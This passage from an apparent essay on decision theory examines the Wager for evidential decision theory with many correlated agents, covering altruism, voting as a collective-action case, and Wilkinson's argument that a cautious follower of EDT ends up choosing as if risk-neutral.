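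These are good reasons to lower one's credence in EDT, but lowering it to zero would require certainty that every reply fails. With 11.4 million weakly correlated agents, a credence of one in a million is enough. MacAskill and colleagues also point out that their argument works for other theories that count non-causal correlations between agents. FDT recommends refusing to pay in XOR Blackmail, so someone who rejects EDT because of that case could still follow the Wager with FDT in place of EDT. She might have fewer correlates to count, though, because FDT disregards merely statistical correlations. A stranger would matter only if he and she were in effect running the same decision procedure.

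### Why only altruists?

If the boxes held money and the player cared only about her own winnings, the strangers in other galaxies would make no difference, because their one-boxing would enrich only them. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) draws the same distinction using a different problem, where a philosopher bets on whether the universe is small or contains a trillion trillion philosophers like him. If it is large, they will all make the same bet. An altruist should count their combined profits and losses, which multiplies the stakes by a trillion trillion, whereas a selfish philosopher should count only his own.

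Most people are neither perfectly impartial nor perfectly selfish. Someone who gives a distant stranger's life a hundredth of the weight she gives a life nearby needs a hundred times as many correlates as an impartial person does. With 1% credence in EDT and a d of one percentage point, she needs about 102,500. If Bostrom's figures are even roughly right, this partiality changes little.

A less obvious problem with the restriction to altruists is that altruism removes many of the cases in which CDT and EDT disagree. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* makes this point about Lewis's prisoner's dilemma. A prisoner who wants to maximise the total winnings, no matter who gets them, should leave the $1,000 under CDT too, because leaving it causes the other prisoner to receive $1,000,000. If Ahmed is right that such dilemmas are the only realistic Newcomb cases, the Wager is aimed at people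 who will rarely have reason to use it, at least when they agree about what is good.

One kind of problem remains for altruists, in which many people must contribute before anyone's contribution does any good. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* imagines an election between Donald and a much better candidate, Daisy. The voter lives in New Jersey, where polls give Daisy between 56% and 64% of the vote and well over a 99% chance of winning the state. Voting would take a couple of hours and almost certainly change nothing, so it is hard to justify under CDT, even for someone who cares about everybody equally. Like Ahmed, the paper argues that EDT can still support voting. An altruist with a small credence in EDT might therefore have reason to vote, by the reasoning of the Wager, and her correlates would be fellow citizens rather than inhabitants of distant galaxies.

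### Must an altruist who follows EDT ignore risk?

Wilkinson draws a further conclusion from the existence of correlated agents. Suppose a rescuer can save one person for certain, or take a gamble that has a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38 people and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves about 1.03 people on average (38/37), so a risk-neutral rescuer should take it. Many people think it is better to be cautious and save the one.

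Decision theorists can represent caution in several ways. One is to let each additional life add less value than the one before, for example by replacing the number of lives with its square root. The gamble is then worth √38/37, or about 0.17, and the sure rescue is worth 1. Lara Buchak's theory instead gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. If we square that chance, the gamble is worth 38/37², or about 0.03.

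Under EDT, the rescuer has to consider everyone whose choice is correlated with hers. If n agents face separate choices of this kind and all decide as she does, she is comparing n certain rescues with n gambles. When n is large, the gambles will almost certainly save more people in total, an average of about 1.03 each. Under the square-root rule, the gambles are already better with 1,000 agents. Wilkinson gives the same figure for the rule that squares probabilities, but that rule requires about 16,500. Either way, a cautious follower of EDT chooses as if she were risk-neutral.

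With finitely many agents there are exceptions. For any given number of repetitions, someone cautious enough would still reject the gambles, and some forms of caution never weaken however often the gamble is repeated. Wilkinson argues that with infinitely many agents the gambles are certain to produce the better outcome overall, and that nobody with a sensible attitude to risk prefers an outcome that is certain to be worse. He thinks a probability of 0.01 or even 0.001 that the universe is infinite is enough, unless the rescuer is so cautious that she would turn down that chance of an infinite gain to avoid a finite loss.

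The argument also assumes that the gambles don't all succeed or fail together. Wilkinson allows some dependence between them if it fades with distance, and he finds it plausible that it does. That is surely right for a roulette wheel, but not for an untested drug that may not work on the human body. If the drug fails here, it will fail for every identical patient in every galaxy, so a million correlated doctors who prescribe it are all making the same bet. Many real moral risks are like this because they come from ignorance about how the world works, not from chance events, so EDT doesn't make caution about them pointless.

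Where the result holds, CDT and EDT can disagree in more cases, including ones without Newcomb's predictor and boxes. If a risk-neutral donor is choosing between a safe charity and a risky one, both theories recommend whichever does more good on average. If the donor is cautious, CDT may favour the safe charity and EDT the risky one. Wilkinson notes that she could avoid this by denying that distant events matter as much as nearby ones, or that her choices are evidence about distant agents, though he finds both denials hard to defend. Someone who thinks risk neutrality is absurd could also treat the result as an argument against EDT. But lowering her credence in EDT may not allow her to be cautious if MacAskill and colleagues are right that even a small credence in it is enough to determine what she should do.
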